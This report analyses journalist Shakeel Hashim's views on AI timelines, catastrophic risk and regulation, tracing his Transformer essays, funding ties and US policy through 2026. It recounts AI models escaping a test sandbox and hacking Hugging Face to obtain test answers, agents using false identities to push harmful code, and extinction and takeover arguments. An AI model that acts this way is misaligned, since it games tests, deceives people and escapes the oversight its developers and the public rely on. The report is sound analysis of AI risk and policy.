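# Shakeel Hashim's views on AI timelines, risk and the case for regulation

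## Who Hashim is and where he states his views

Shakeel Hashim is a London-based journalist who founded and edits *Transformer*, an online publication about the politics of advanced artificial intelligence. He thinks AI may become very powerful soon, though he is unsure when, and he wants governments to regulate it. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, the media reporter Max Tani (2025) described a widening battle between accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose most rules specific to it, and a camp that distrusts AI development without guardrails. Many in the second camp come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Hashim is much closer to the second camp and used to work for one of its central organisations.

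He came to the subject through business and technology journalism. He has a degree in philosophy, politics and economics from Oxford, according to his profile on the site of Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. The trade site Talking Biz News listed his early jobs as digital journalist at News UK, analyst at the finance newsletter Finimize, and then newsletter producer and growth manager at the technology site Protocol, which he joined in February 2020. He was later a news editor at The Economist, and left to become head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement.

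That last job was advocacy, and he also advised many AI safety organisations on how to communicate. In a comment on his profile page, *Shakeel Hashim*, on the movement's online forum, he discussed how to tell whether a public campaign succeeds. He had asked people in Washington what had raised political interest in AI safety, and they "overwhelmingly cited the CAIS letter", the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He took this as a fairly good sign that the letter had worked. So he had thought professionally about how to influence policymakers before he reported on AI policy.

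### The launch of Transformer

*Transformer* began as a private weekly summary of AI news, which Hashim emailed to hundreds of people in government, academia and non-profits for about a year. He opened it to everyone in 2024. He described it in the launch note as a briefing focused on AI safety and written for policymakers, with occasional articles of his own. The first articles included one on Meta's lobbyists and another on safety-minded staff leaving OpenAI.

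In the same note Hashim described AI as "a very big deal" and called for regulation and for closer scrutiny of the powerful interests involved. This position is broad enough that someone who worried only about deepfakes or lost jobs could have agreed with it. He named no law, date or particular disaster. His more specific claims came later and need their own defence.

Many newsrooms ask reporters to keep opinions like these to themselves. Hashim said, "I don't believe in hiding them in pursuit of 'objectivity'". He likened *Transformer* to The Economist, "unashamedly opinionated", and said he trusted readers to make up their own minds. He did not elaborate much, but the usual argument is that a concealed opinion still affects which stories a reporter considers important, and readers can allow for a leaning only if they know about it. The argument's weakness is that disclosure shows which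 way a reporter leans but not how strongly. Hashim partly addressed this by promising to aim for complete accuracy and correct his errors, which at least keeps the facts separate from the opinions.

A second reason appears in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. Hashim complained of a gap between reporters and AI researchers over artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he meant AI that can do all or very nearly all of what a human can do. Many researchers thought it was possible and close. In his experience, most journalists did not believe this, and some thought the talk was marketing. He called their scepticism "very justified", because technologists have so often promised to change the world and failed. But he wanted reporters to treat the claim as a hypothesis and work through what would happen to the economy, politics and the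 climate if AGI arrived in two years. On this view, a reporter who treats the idea as just a strange belief has already taken a side, whatever the tone of the article.

He also told Filan that he uses *Transformer* to highlight arguments he thinks are good. His example was compute thresholds, which are rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He thought supporters had sound reasons for them but nobody had set those reasons out briefly, so he did. He had also reported on the lobbying against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, including what he considered very misleading claims by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In much of his work, he both reports and looks for the best short version of a case he already finds persuasive.

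### From newsletter to newsroom

In April 2025 Hashim advertised for a managing editor and a reporter, saying he wanted to make Transformer the leading publication for people who make decisions about AI. He relaunched it that September, calling it Transformer 2.0. Jasper Jackson, formerly of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, was managing editor, and Celia Ford, a neuroscientist turned reporter, was based in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jamie Condliffe would edit a new section of opinion pieces by outside writers. By April 2026, when Hashim was recruiting a head of audience, Transformer had a newsroom of four and more than 11,000 subscribers, and he wanted over 20,000 by the end of the year (Transformer, 2026).

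Transformer now has a staff, and its About page states the team's shared views, which are milder than those Hashim stated alone. The team sees a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also see a chance that it would bring risks to society as a whole. They do not claim to know how likely any of this is or when it might happen, only that the odds over the coming decades are high enough to take seriously. These core views do not include regulation. Hashim's 2024 call for it was his own, and joining Transformer did not commit his colleagues to it.

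### The publisher and its money

*Transformer* belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit founded in 2022. Hashim sits on Tarbell's leadership team and has been its grants director and a journalist in residence. Tarbell makes grants and pays early-career journalists to cover AI in established newsrooms, including Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. In October 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reported a new programme that aims to give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Semafor's report on the programme, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026), included a description of Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement".

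Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of public records of AI safety grants, puts Tarbell's funding since 2022 at about $26 million. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, supplied 89% of it. The foundation grew out of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Tani describes it as having ties to Anthropic, an AI company that *Transformer* covers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave $150,000, less than 1% of the total. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates that support to 2024.

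Hashim disclosed his main conflict of interest from the start. In his launch note, he wrote that Open Philanthropy funded Tarbell "in part", that Tarbell's support kept *Transformer* free to read, and that he had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism and advised safety groups. He added that neither funder had editorial control, "but the potential for bias is there". "In part" looks like an understatement beside the 89%, although that figure covers the whole period to late 2026 rather than the funding when he wrote. *Transformer*'s current *Editorial standards and ethics* is more direct, naming Coefficient Giving as the publication's primary funder.

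The same policy bars funders from choosing or reviewing stories and requires a disclosure whenever an article covers a funder. *Transformer* takes no advertising, and staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. The disclosure rules do not cover friendships, which matters somewhat because AI policy is a small field. The policy treats the views of *Transformer* and Tarbell as separate, but Hashim helps lead both.

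Hashim followed the disclosure rule in September 2025, when he assessed a bill by Senator Ted Cruz that would let companies apply for waivers from federal AI rules. His *Transformer* essay, *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, quoted Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, who had said that the bill would make any AI regulation from Congress irrelevant. Hashim wrote that Kleinman was "perhaps overstating it" but "directionally correct", and added that the institute funds *Transformer*'s publisher. He also liked parts of the bill, including its requirements on risk assessment. One essay cannot establish his independence, but he did gently correct a funder in public.

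### The charge of bias

The most direct attack on Hashim's background has come from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections), according to Axios's *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Build American AI has campaigned for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The super PAC's largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

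Leamer made his charge in early 2026, when *Transformer* asked him to comment on an investigation into the finances of groups around him. The resulting article, *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, reports his claim that the publication, its editor and its staff had taken money from, or worked for, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Tarbell. He said all three were committed to "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". *Transformer* responded with a link to its full list of donors and noted that Leamer had not provided his own when asked.

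Leamer described the three connections correctly, and Hashim had published them all two years earlier. Leamer offered no evidence of a crusade, and his statement did not identify an error in the article. He has an obvious interest of his own. He could still be right about Hashim's interests, though, and people with less at stake have expressed a related worry better.

These critics objected to Tarbell's fellowships, not to Hashim. In 2025 OpenAI complained to NBC News that a Tarbell fellow had written a story about the company's legal threats against its non-profit critics, and that the Future of Life Institute, which featured in the story, was one of Tarbell's funders. NBC added a disclosure. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates the center's funding from what its fellows write. Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, some of them positive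 about AI, but thought editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view. The education writer Stephen Downes rejected the firewall defence, arguing that Tarbell has already exercised its influence by choosing whom to fund.

Downes's point applies rather well to *Transformer*. Coefficient Giving does not need to suggest stories to Hashim, because his opinions were public before the foundation became his newsroom's main backer. Even perfect editorial independence does not answer this objection. Because a rich donor who shares a view can pay for a good deal of polish, *Transformer*'s size and polish give readers no reason to think its editor is right. The objection does not weaken his arguments, which anyone can check against the evidence.

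### Which words are his

Other people have written much of *Transformer* since the relaunch, so a statement in it is not necessarily Hashim's opinion. Essays under his name alone and his answers in interviews do give his own views. The weekly briefing can have several authors. Transformer's home page credits the 13 March 2026 edition, "The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion", jointly to Hashim, Ford and their colleague Veronica Irwin. Signatures within an edition identify who wrote each signed piece. In the issue with the Cruz essay, Hashim signed the opening piece and Jackson signed the next, on a British infrastructure deal. The short unsigned items further down are not evidence of Hashim's own views.

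This report attributes staff articles to their writers, even when Hashim helped with them. The investigation of OpenAI and Leading the Future, for example, credits him only with "additional reporting." He presumably approved it as editor, but editors publish many articles they would not have written, and Hashim has said that his writers disagree among themselves. His launch note also pointed readers to his Twitter (now X) account for his opinions. Posts there count as his views if the original is available or has been reliably reported, but an opponent's paraphrase is not enough.

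### The terms of the argument

Hashim often uses four terms in his writing. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or of damage on a national scale or larger, and existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or control of its future. Many catastrophes would not be existential, so an argument for preparing for catastrophes need not depend on existential risk.

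A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a company has no legal duty to keep. A transparency law makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm that a product or action causes. The US government's AI testing body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, when Hashim wrote about it.

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. They depend heavily on whether and how quickly recursive self-improvement gets going, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The "intelligence explosion" in the March headline is a very fast version of this process.

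## How soon and how dangerous he thinks advanced AI will be

Hashim makes three claims about advanced AI, and he is surer of some than others. He has no doubt that AI is improving fast. He thinks transformative AI may come soon, but he nearly always says so conditionally or by citing someone else's forecast. He also thinks it could cause a catastrophe, and he became noticeably firmer about that in the summer of 2026, after AI models under test broke into real companies' computers. Each claim needs its own evidence, because fast progress could still stall before it transforms anything, and a transformation could go well.

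Hashim's most cautious statement on timing is in his September 2025 relaunch post for Transformer, which, like the About page, refers only to a substantial chance "in the coming decades". That wording is consistent with expecting nothing dramatic before 2045. He had seemed more inclined towards short timelines when he spoke to Filan a year earlier. People at the workshop where they met were discussing AGI by the end of the following year, which Hashim thought unlikely, though he saw "a non-negligible chance" of it. They spoke before the US election of November 2024, so the date was the end of 2025. It passed without AGI, but this is only weak evidence against his view because he had called it unlikely. He also told Filan there were "lots of good reasons to believe that they will do it", without listing them, but his later essays give some.

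### Three essays on speed

In October 2025, after attending The Curve, a conference for people preoccupied with AGI, Hashim wrote *We're all behind The Curve* for Transformer. Most commentators were then asking whether AI investment was a bubble, while people at the conference were discussing legal personhood for AI, an economy dominated by AI agents, and whether advances in AI would bring regime change in the United States. Hashim argued that if the attendees were right, even another Great Recession "would pale in comparison".

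Most of the essay's argument depends on that "if". His own evidence was a remark about "the pace of progress so far", with no figures. The rest was testimony from people who had chosen to attend such a conference, though he noted that a few were sceptics. He did take the bubble seriously, and wrote that a crash would make it harder to prepare for AI's dangers.

That December, in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), he cited figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o1, the best model available at the end of 2024, had a time horizon of 41 minutes. A year later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 53 minutes, about two doublings.

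Hashim inferred that progress had not slowed but had become harder to see. Chatbots already answered most people's questions well enough, so the gains showed up in coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision and which few journalists or policymakers use. Some enthusiasts said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already counted as AGI, which Hashim called "an overstatement".

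The METR figures are good evidence that AI was getting better at software, but weaker evidence for his further claim that AI is "on track to be far more than a normal technology". A system that fails half the time is not much use unsupervised, and software is unusual because anyone can check a program by running it.

By March 2026 he was writing about AI that does AI research. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* relied mostly on statements from AI companies and their staff. Time reported that Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the code for Anthropic's future models. OpenAI said one of its models had helped build itself, and Google DeepMind said one of its own had made its training more efficient. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expected AI "research interns" by September 2026 and was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR,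 gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2026.

Those are the only dates and odds in the essay, and none of them is Hashim's. He pointed out that Cotra's number leaves a 90% chance that this won't happen. He added that OpenAI's best model solved only 8% of the tasks on a benchmark built from the company's own research bottlenecks, and that a shortage of computing power might limit any speed-up. He also said that outsiders could barely see how much AI was already accelerating the work. So he asked governments to demand data on automated research and to draw up plans, which are reasonable requests even if the chance is only 10%.

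He was less careful when he wrote that the one thing we can predict "with confidence" is that "once a takeoff starts, there will be no time left to think". He had just allowed that computing power might hold a takeoff back, which would leave some time. He didn't need the claim to argue for planning early, because a modest chance of having very little time is already a good reason to do so.

In July, Hashim still relied on other people's timelines. In Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, he argued that a temporary American lead in computing power could become permanent if automated research set off a loop of self-improvement. He wrote that the lead was critical, especially if transformative AI arrives as soon as OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but he did not say whether he shares that belief.

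### What 2026 showed

In the December essay, Hashim wrote that public neglect of coding agents "may well change next year" as their impact became visible "across society and the economy".

Investors reacted first. By late April, AI agents had erased $2 trillion from the value of public software companies in ten weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). According to the issue of Transformer that carried the March essay, the software company Atlassian cut a tenth of its workforce after its shares fell 84% from their peak, and Amazon reportedly summoned engineers to discuss a run of incidents caused by AI coding tools, including one that took its website and app down for six hours. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, the 31 July issue, put reported job cuts at US technology companies at nearly 140,000 for the year so far. Visa gave AI as one of its reasons for laying off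 about 2,600 people.

So he was right that people would notice, but it is less clear whether they were seeing large economic effects. Share prices reflect what investors expect to happen, and a company that wants to cut staff anyway may blame AI because that sounds better than the real reason. US growth in the second quarter was only 1.5%, and imports of AI chips had helped to lower it.

The later evidence on AI-led research is less direct. A reader commented under the March essay that writing code is the mechanical part of research and that the hard part is judgement, such as knowing which dead ends to abandon. The reader said no benchmark existed for automating that judgement. In August Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reported that Astra, an internal version of OpenAI's next major model, had solved or made "substantial progress" on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical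 computer science. Such work takes some sense of which approaches to abandon, but open problems are already defined, and choosing what to work on is a large part of research.

Hashim's caveat about computing power still looks reasonable. In July he wrote in Transformer that OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" around eight times the effective computing power that the Chinese company DeepSeek has in total. If one such project needs that much, a shortage of chips could slow AI self-improvement even if the models are good enough.

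### The case for slower change

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. His view doesn't fit the mood of the March essay, but it is compatible with nearly everything Hashim has asserted. "More than a decade" falls within "the coming decades", and Ord stressed that he meant "probably". They could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much attention an unlikely explosion deserves.

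The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI could transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but expect this to take decades. They think the pace depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Hashim's December phrase, "far more than a normal technology", seems to be a reply to their title.

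Their argument applies most strongly to the December essay, where Hashim generalised from software tasks to society in a few lines. They seem to be right about the economy so far, since capabilities multiplied in a year and working life changed much less. But slow adoption offers little protection against accidents. The model at the centre of the worst incident of July 2026 was an internal prototype that no customer had used.

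### What he accepts about extinction

Hashim's fullest treatment of existential risk is Transformer's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They reason that intelligence brings power, that companies are building ever more intelligent systems they don't understand and can't reliably control, and that these systems' goals would probably conflict with ours. Hashim found this argument "fairly intuitive". He liked their comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to seek calories but produced a species that invented calorie-free sweeteners. He also agreed that AI developers talk about the danger in a way that engineers in other fields would consider negligent.

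He did not go as far as the book's title. He wrote that the book does not satisfactorily explain why a superintelligence with alien goals would "necessarily" exterminate us, since humans dominate monkeys but keep them around. He also thought the book undersold its own case by neglecting the growing experimental evidence that many of the concerns it raises "have begun to materialize". Much of the rest of the review is about the prose, which he found smug and painful to read.

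One reader replied to the monkey point in the comments that more than half of primate species are endangered, mostly as a side effect of people wanting timber and farmland, so the monkeys' survival is little evidence of human restraint. This is a good reply, and it weakens the comparison. It doesn't justify the word "necessarily", because endangered species are not extinct. But a humanity that survived the way wild primates do would have lost control of its future, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

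Hashim was also unpersuaded by the book's remedies. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight top-end chips, a ban on publishing research into more powerful AI techniques, and treaties backed by the threat of bombing data centres. He called these measures "draconian" and thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not shown why milder ones would fail. But he agreed that until someone works out how to make advanced AI safe, "we must, at some point, stop climbing". He did not specify that point, though he wrote that if no "warning shot" is likely before superintelligence, shutting everything down now "may indeed be sensible".

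### The Hugging Face incident

Less than a year later he decided that a warning shot had come. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models got out of their sandbox, the closed-off computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before and blamed an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose it was. The models had been misbehaving for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to a Reuters report that Transformer cited.

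Hashim responded with an essay called *AI's warning shot has arrived*, which Transformer described as his account of why the hack was "a watershed moment". Many people shared that reading. Kahn and Forlini (2026) also used the phrase "warning shot", in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in a Fortune commentary that such a hack had been only a matter of time (*Helen Toner*, 2026).

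The reasoning in his book review implies that a warning shot weakens the argument for shutting everything down immediately, because it alerts the world before the fatal step, but also removes the excuse for doing nothing.

Several writers doubted that the incident meant so much. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and that the models were not pursuing a goal of their own. OpenAI had told them to score well at hacking, and they cheated. Transformer reported in August that the Washington Post's editorial board objected to the word "escape". The board wrote that it suggests a captive that "wanted out and schemed past its keepers", whereas "lab leak" puts the responsibility on the people who failed to prevent it. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, resisted the idea that AI systems are developing minds of their own,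 and noted that people don't fear many very capable systems, such as Tesla's self-driving software, going rogue. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observed that little about the hack was new.

The Post is right about responsibility, and its wording is a useful check on talk of AI "wanting" freedom. The event is no less worrying for that, because an AI system, like a virus in a laboratory, can be dangerous without wanting to get out. The point about novelty is more awkward for Hashim. If researchers had already seen most of this behaviour, the hack mattered more for its political effect than as new evidence, and "watershed" describes the political effect better. The hack added almost no evidence about timelines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared that month that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman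 thinks the singularity is already here*, reported an expert's reply that the breach did not prove it.

### Why better testing is not enough for him

More incidents came to light within two weeks, and in August Hashim addressed some of these objections in Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. He wrote that a model had broken out only in the Hugging Face hack. In other cases, an outside testing firm had given models internet access by mistake, or the UK's AI Security Institute had given it to them on purpose.

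He concluded that testing must improve, with closer monitoring and quicker ways to shut a model down, because detection had taken at least days in every case and sometimes months. But he thought good laboratories would solve only part of the problem, because models in ordinary use are connected to the internet. Some customers and employees can use versions without the usual safeguards, and models that anyone can download may soon be as capable, with no safeguards at all. Powerful models will therefore have opportunities to do harm, so he thought the important question was whether they would take them.

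The British tests gave him his best evidence that they might. In those tests, an agent used false identities to try to get the people who run a real software project to accept harmful code, and at one point it carried on after recognising that the site was real. Missing alignment training, which Fortune raised about the Hugging Face models, can't explain this behaviour. Hashim stressed that the models in the British tests had received that training and that their developers' written rules forbid deception. He quoted the institute's statement that it had never before seen such risks "manifest this clearly" in the real world, but left out its warning, which Transformer printed the same week, that readers should interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

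That week's briefing summarised his conclusion as a call for better testing "and to solve alignment before training more powerful systems". The second demand is far bigger than the first, but he did not set it out in the essay, which ends by urging governments to act, or explain how anyone would know that alignment had been solved. He quoted Paul Christiano, until recently head of AI safety at CAISI, who wrote that today's systems are not aligned with human intent and that developers will probably train stronger ones that also take unintended actions. Hashim wrote that the last few weeks "show that this is the case".

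The break-ins confirm what he says about today's systems. But they are a handful of incidents that became known because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often models misbehave or whether stronger ones will do so more. The damage also fell far short of mass death. A catastrophe would require much more capable models, so his argument about danger depends on his argument about how soon AI will advance, where he is less certain. He has not estimated the probability of a catastrophe. In July, Transformer, which he edits, reported on a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, but the report did not include an estimate from him. On average, the experts gave about a 21% chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm within five years.

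The closest Hashim has come to giving a probability is a political prediction. In the essay that opened that same July issue, he wrote that a slowdown in AI was "more likely than not". More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had just signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Hashim expected companies to hold models back for fear of blame, and governments then to restrict releases and eventually internal research. He expected China to do the same because it faced the same dangers, leaving both countries with a limit on capabilities that would rise only as safety improved. He admitted that this might seem, and perhaps was, "hopelessly optimistic or naive".

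## Why he thinks voluntary commitments are not enough

The slowdown that Hashim predicted in July would begin with companies holding models back because they feared blame. He doesn't expect restraint to last when the only thing behind it is a company's word. His argument for law is scattered across several essays, and put together it has four steps:

1. AI models will become capable enough to threaten national security.
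2. Companies' promises of restraint give way under competition.
3. Governments will then intervene, even if they dislike regulation.
4. Open, binding rules are better than company promises or improvised government control.

This ordering is a reconstruction. Hashim explicitly makes the claims about national security and intervention in Transformer's June 2026 piece *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*. He has also said flatly that voluntary commitments don't work, but the explanation based on competition comes mainly from Anthropic, whose reasoning he accepted. He expresses his preference for open, binding rules in two other essays, but doesn't compare all the options in either.

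### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The claim about promises comes from *The end of voluntary pauses*, Transformer's issue of 27 February 2026. Three people share the issue's byline, but Hashim alone signed the opening essay. Anthropic had just rewritten its responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In the old policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe, whatever its competitors did. The new policy drops that promise, except that Anthropic says it will keep its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

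Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it has withdrawn its promise to pause alone in a close race, when it would lose the most by pausing.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Hashim that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, and that this "hasn't materialized as of yet". He argued that Anthropic needs frontier models for its safety research, and would lose its credibility on risk if it stopped training them while others went ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the idea of such policies, said the old commitments had created pressure to underplay what models could do in internal risk assessments, without much benefit to safety.

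Hashim granted that "on its own terms, the logic makes sense", since Anthropic adds little danger by releasing its own version of something dangerous if OpenAI is willing to release one. He still found the change in policy "disquieting". The old policy expressed the principle that a company should not build what it can't confidently make safe, and he wrote that all that remained was an admission that "voluntary commitments simply won't work".

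Hashim also objected to Anthropic's statement that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone. He thought "will not" was more accurate, and he is right that nobody was forcing Anthropic to continue. But his argument for law depends on "cannot" being at least partly true. If Anthropic was merely unwilling, a more scrupulous company might keep the same promise. Anthropic's failure is evidence about other companies only if keeping such a promise puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. In that case a law has an obvious advantage, because it can bind all of them at once.

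### The White House promises of 2023

One broken pledge is weak evidence about voluntary commitments in general, but an earlier set of pledges offers a broader test. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would do safety research, reward outsiders who found flaws, and test their own models for weaknesses by attacking them before release. A year later, the journalist Lynette Bye checked on their progress for Transformer in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* and found that adherence was "patchy".

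Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told her that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models, although the commitments covered them. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the commitments. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC said that outsiders couldn't judge the companies' testing because they didn't know the results or even what the tests were for.

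Several people told Bye that the commitments had still been a good first step, since they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how ideas worked in practice. A later academic study is more favourable to the companies than Hashim's "simply won't work". Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies' public behaviour against the eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, though scores varied widely.

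A high score is less impressive when a promise is worded so loosely that a weak programme can satisfy it. Still, the record suggests a narrower claim than Hashim's. Companies will keep many promises that require little sacrifice. Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by keeping the pause pledge, and none of the 2023 commitments required a comparable sacrifice.

Karnofsky's reason also raises a problem for legislation. If a statute ordered a company to stop whenever its own assessment found a model unsafe, the company would have the same motive to underplay the model's abilities, and probably a stronger one. Binding rules would therefore need someone else to run the tests. Chris Painter of METR, the testing group, had told Bye much the same in 2024: "Eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth." Hashim didn't make this point in February, but his June essay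 centred on government testing.

### Claude Mythos and the June order

Donald Trump's government looked very unlikely to test AI models. On the first day of his second term, he revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required AI companies to disclose details of their internal safety testing. A month later his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

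Then Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding security flaws in software. Hashim thought it "very clearly" presented risks to national security. The best evidence for this is the response of officials who liked neither AI regulation nor Anthropic. About a month before the June order, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hashim discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The White House seemed to fear that the wrong people would get access to the model's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government.

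On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that made testing more regular. Companies may share new frontier models with the government before release. If a model passes a classified threshold for hacking ability, the government gets exclusive access for up to 30 days, apparently so it can secure critical infrastructure before attackers have similar tools. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* says this period comes before release to "other trusted partners". The National Security Agency administers the classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

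Hashim took the order as proof of AI safety advocates' long-standing argument that "you can't not regulate AI". He wrote that once models are capable enough, even a government that opposes regulation has to respond on national security grounds. He also listed the order's gaps: participation is voluntary, though he expected "immense pressure to comply"; it doesn't specify what happens if a model turns out to be unacceptably risky; and it covers only hacking. He thought a similar scheme for biological risks would "no doubt be needed soon". By August the White House had reportedly asked senior officials to look into those risks, according to Transformer.

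These are big gaps for an order that had, in Hashim's words, "crushed the dreams of regulation opponents". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the order as a sign that the accelerationists were still in charge, and a good deal supports that reading. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the signed version expressly disclaims any authority to require licences, permits or clearance before release.

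CSIS describes the order's requirements more accurately, since it requires very little, but Hashim better describes the change in policy. An administration that began by scrapping disclosure rules was now running classified tests. Mythos is good evidence for his claim if "regulate" means that the government will want early access to dangerous models and a say over who gets them, but it is poor evidence that binding rules must follow. The June scheme is itself a voluntary commitment, with the government as a party, so his February objection applies to it too.

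### Why he wants open rules

Hashim wrote that private companies "should not unilaterally decide" how to deploy capabilities like those of Mythos, and he did not fault the White House for intervening. He objected that the government had no specific authority to block a release and no threshold for when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, and the government's only leverage was the threat of making a bad relationship worse. The government had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

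He added that Trump's supporters might like this much discretion under Trump but "certainly won't" if Democrats win in 2028. This is one of his better arguments, because even people who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated have a reason to want the limits written down if they expect their side to lose an election at some point.

The June order was supposed to replace such improvisation with predictable rules. In an August essay in Transformer, Hashim argued that the detailed framework made under it had not done so. The framework applied to models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks", and reportedly defined neither term clearly. It exempted models that anyone can download, though according to a report that week, the administration was reconsidering this. It also reportedly encouraged companies to wait until a model was nearly ready for the public before sharing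 it, and then barred the companies' own staff from using that version. Hashim repeated a warning from the AI researcher John Schulman that companies might respond by running earlier, less safe versions internally.

Nobody outside a few companies could check any of this, because the White House would not publish the framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting on the framework that week. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a sceptic of regulation, accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmark but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Hashim agreed, because outside experts could find mistakes in a public framework and help check that companies followed it. Apart from these practical benefits,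 he thought that "in a democracy, the rules are public". He wanted Congress to take over, since publishing the framework would still leave the power in the White House.

In February Hashim called Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands "principled — and admirable". A few months later he said that companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy powerful models. These views seem to be in tension, but they are consistent if he objects to anyone, whether a company or the government, having unchecked discretion over how models are used. A law could limit what the Pentagon does with a model as well as what Anthropic releases. This reading is an inference, but it explains both essays better than a simple preference for government over business.

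Hashim thinks the strictness of the rules should match the danger. In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, he asked why Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes policy proposals that are "so timid" when he believes extreme danger may be near.

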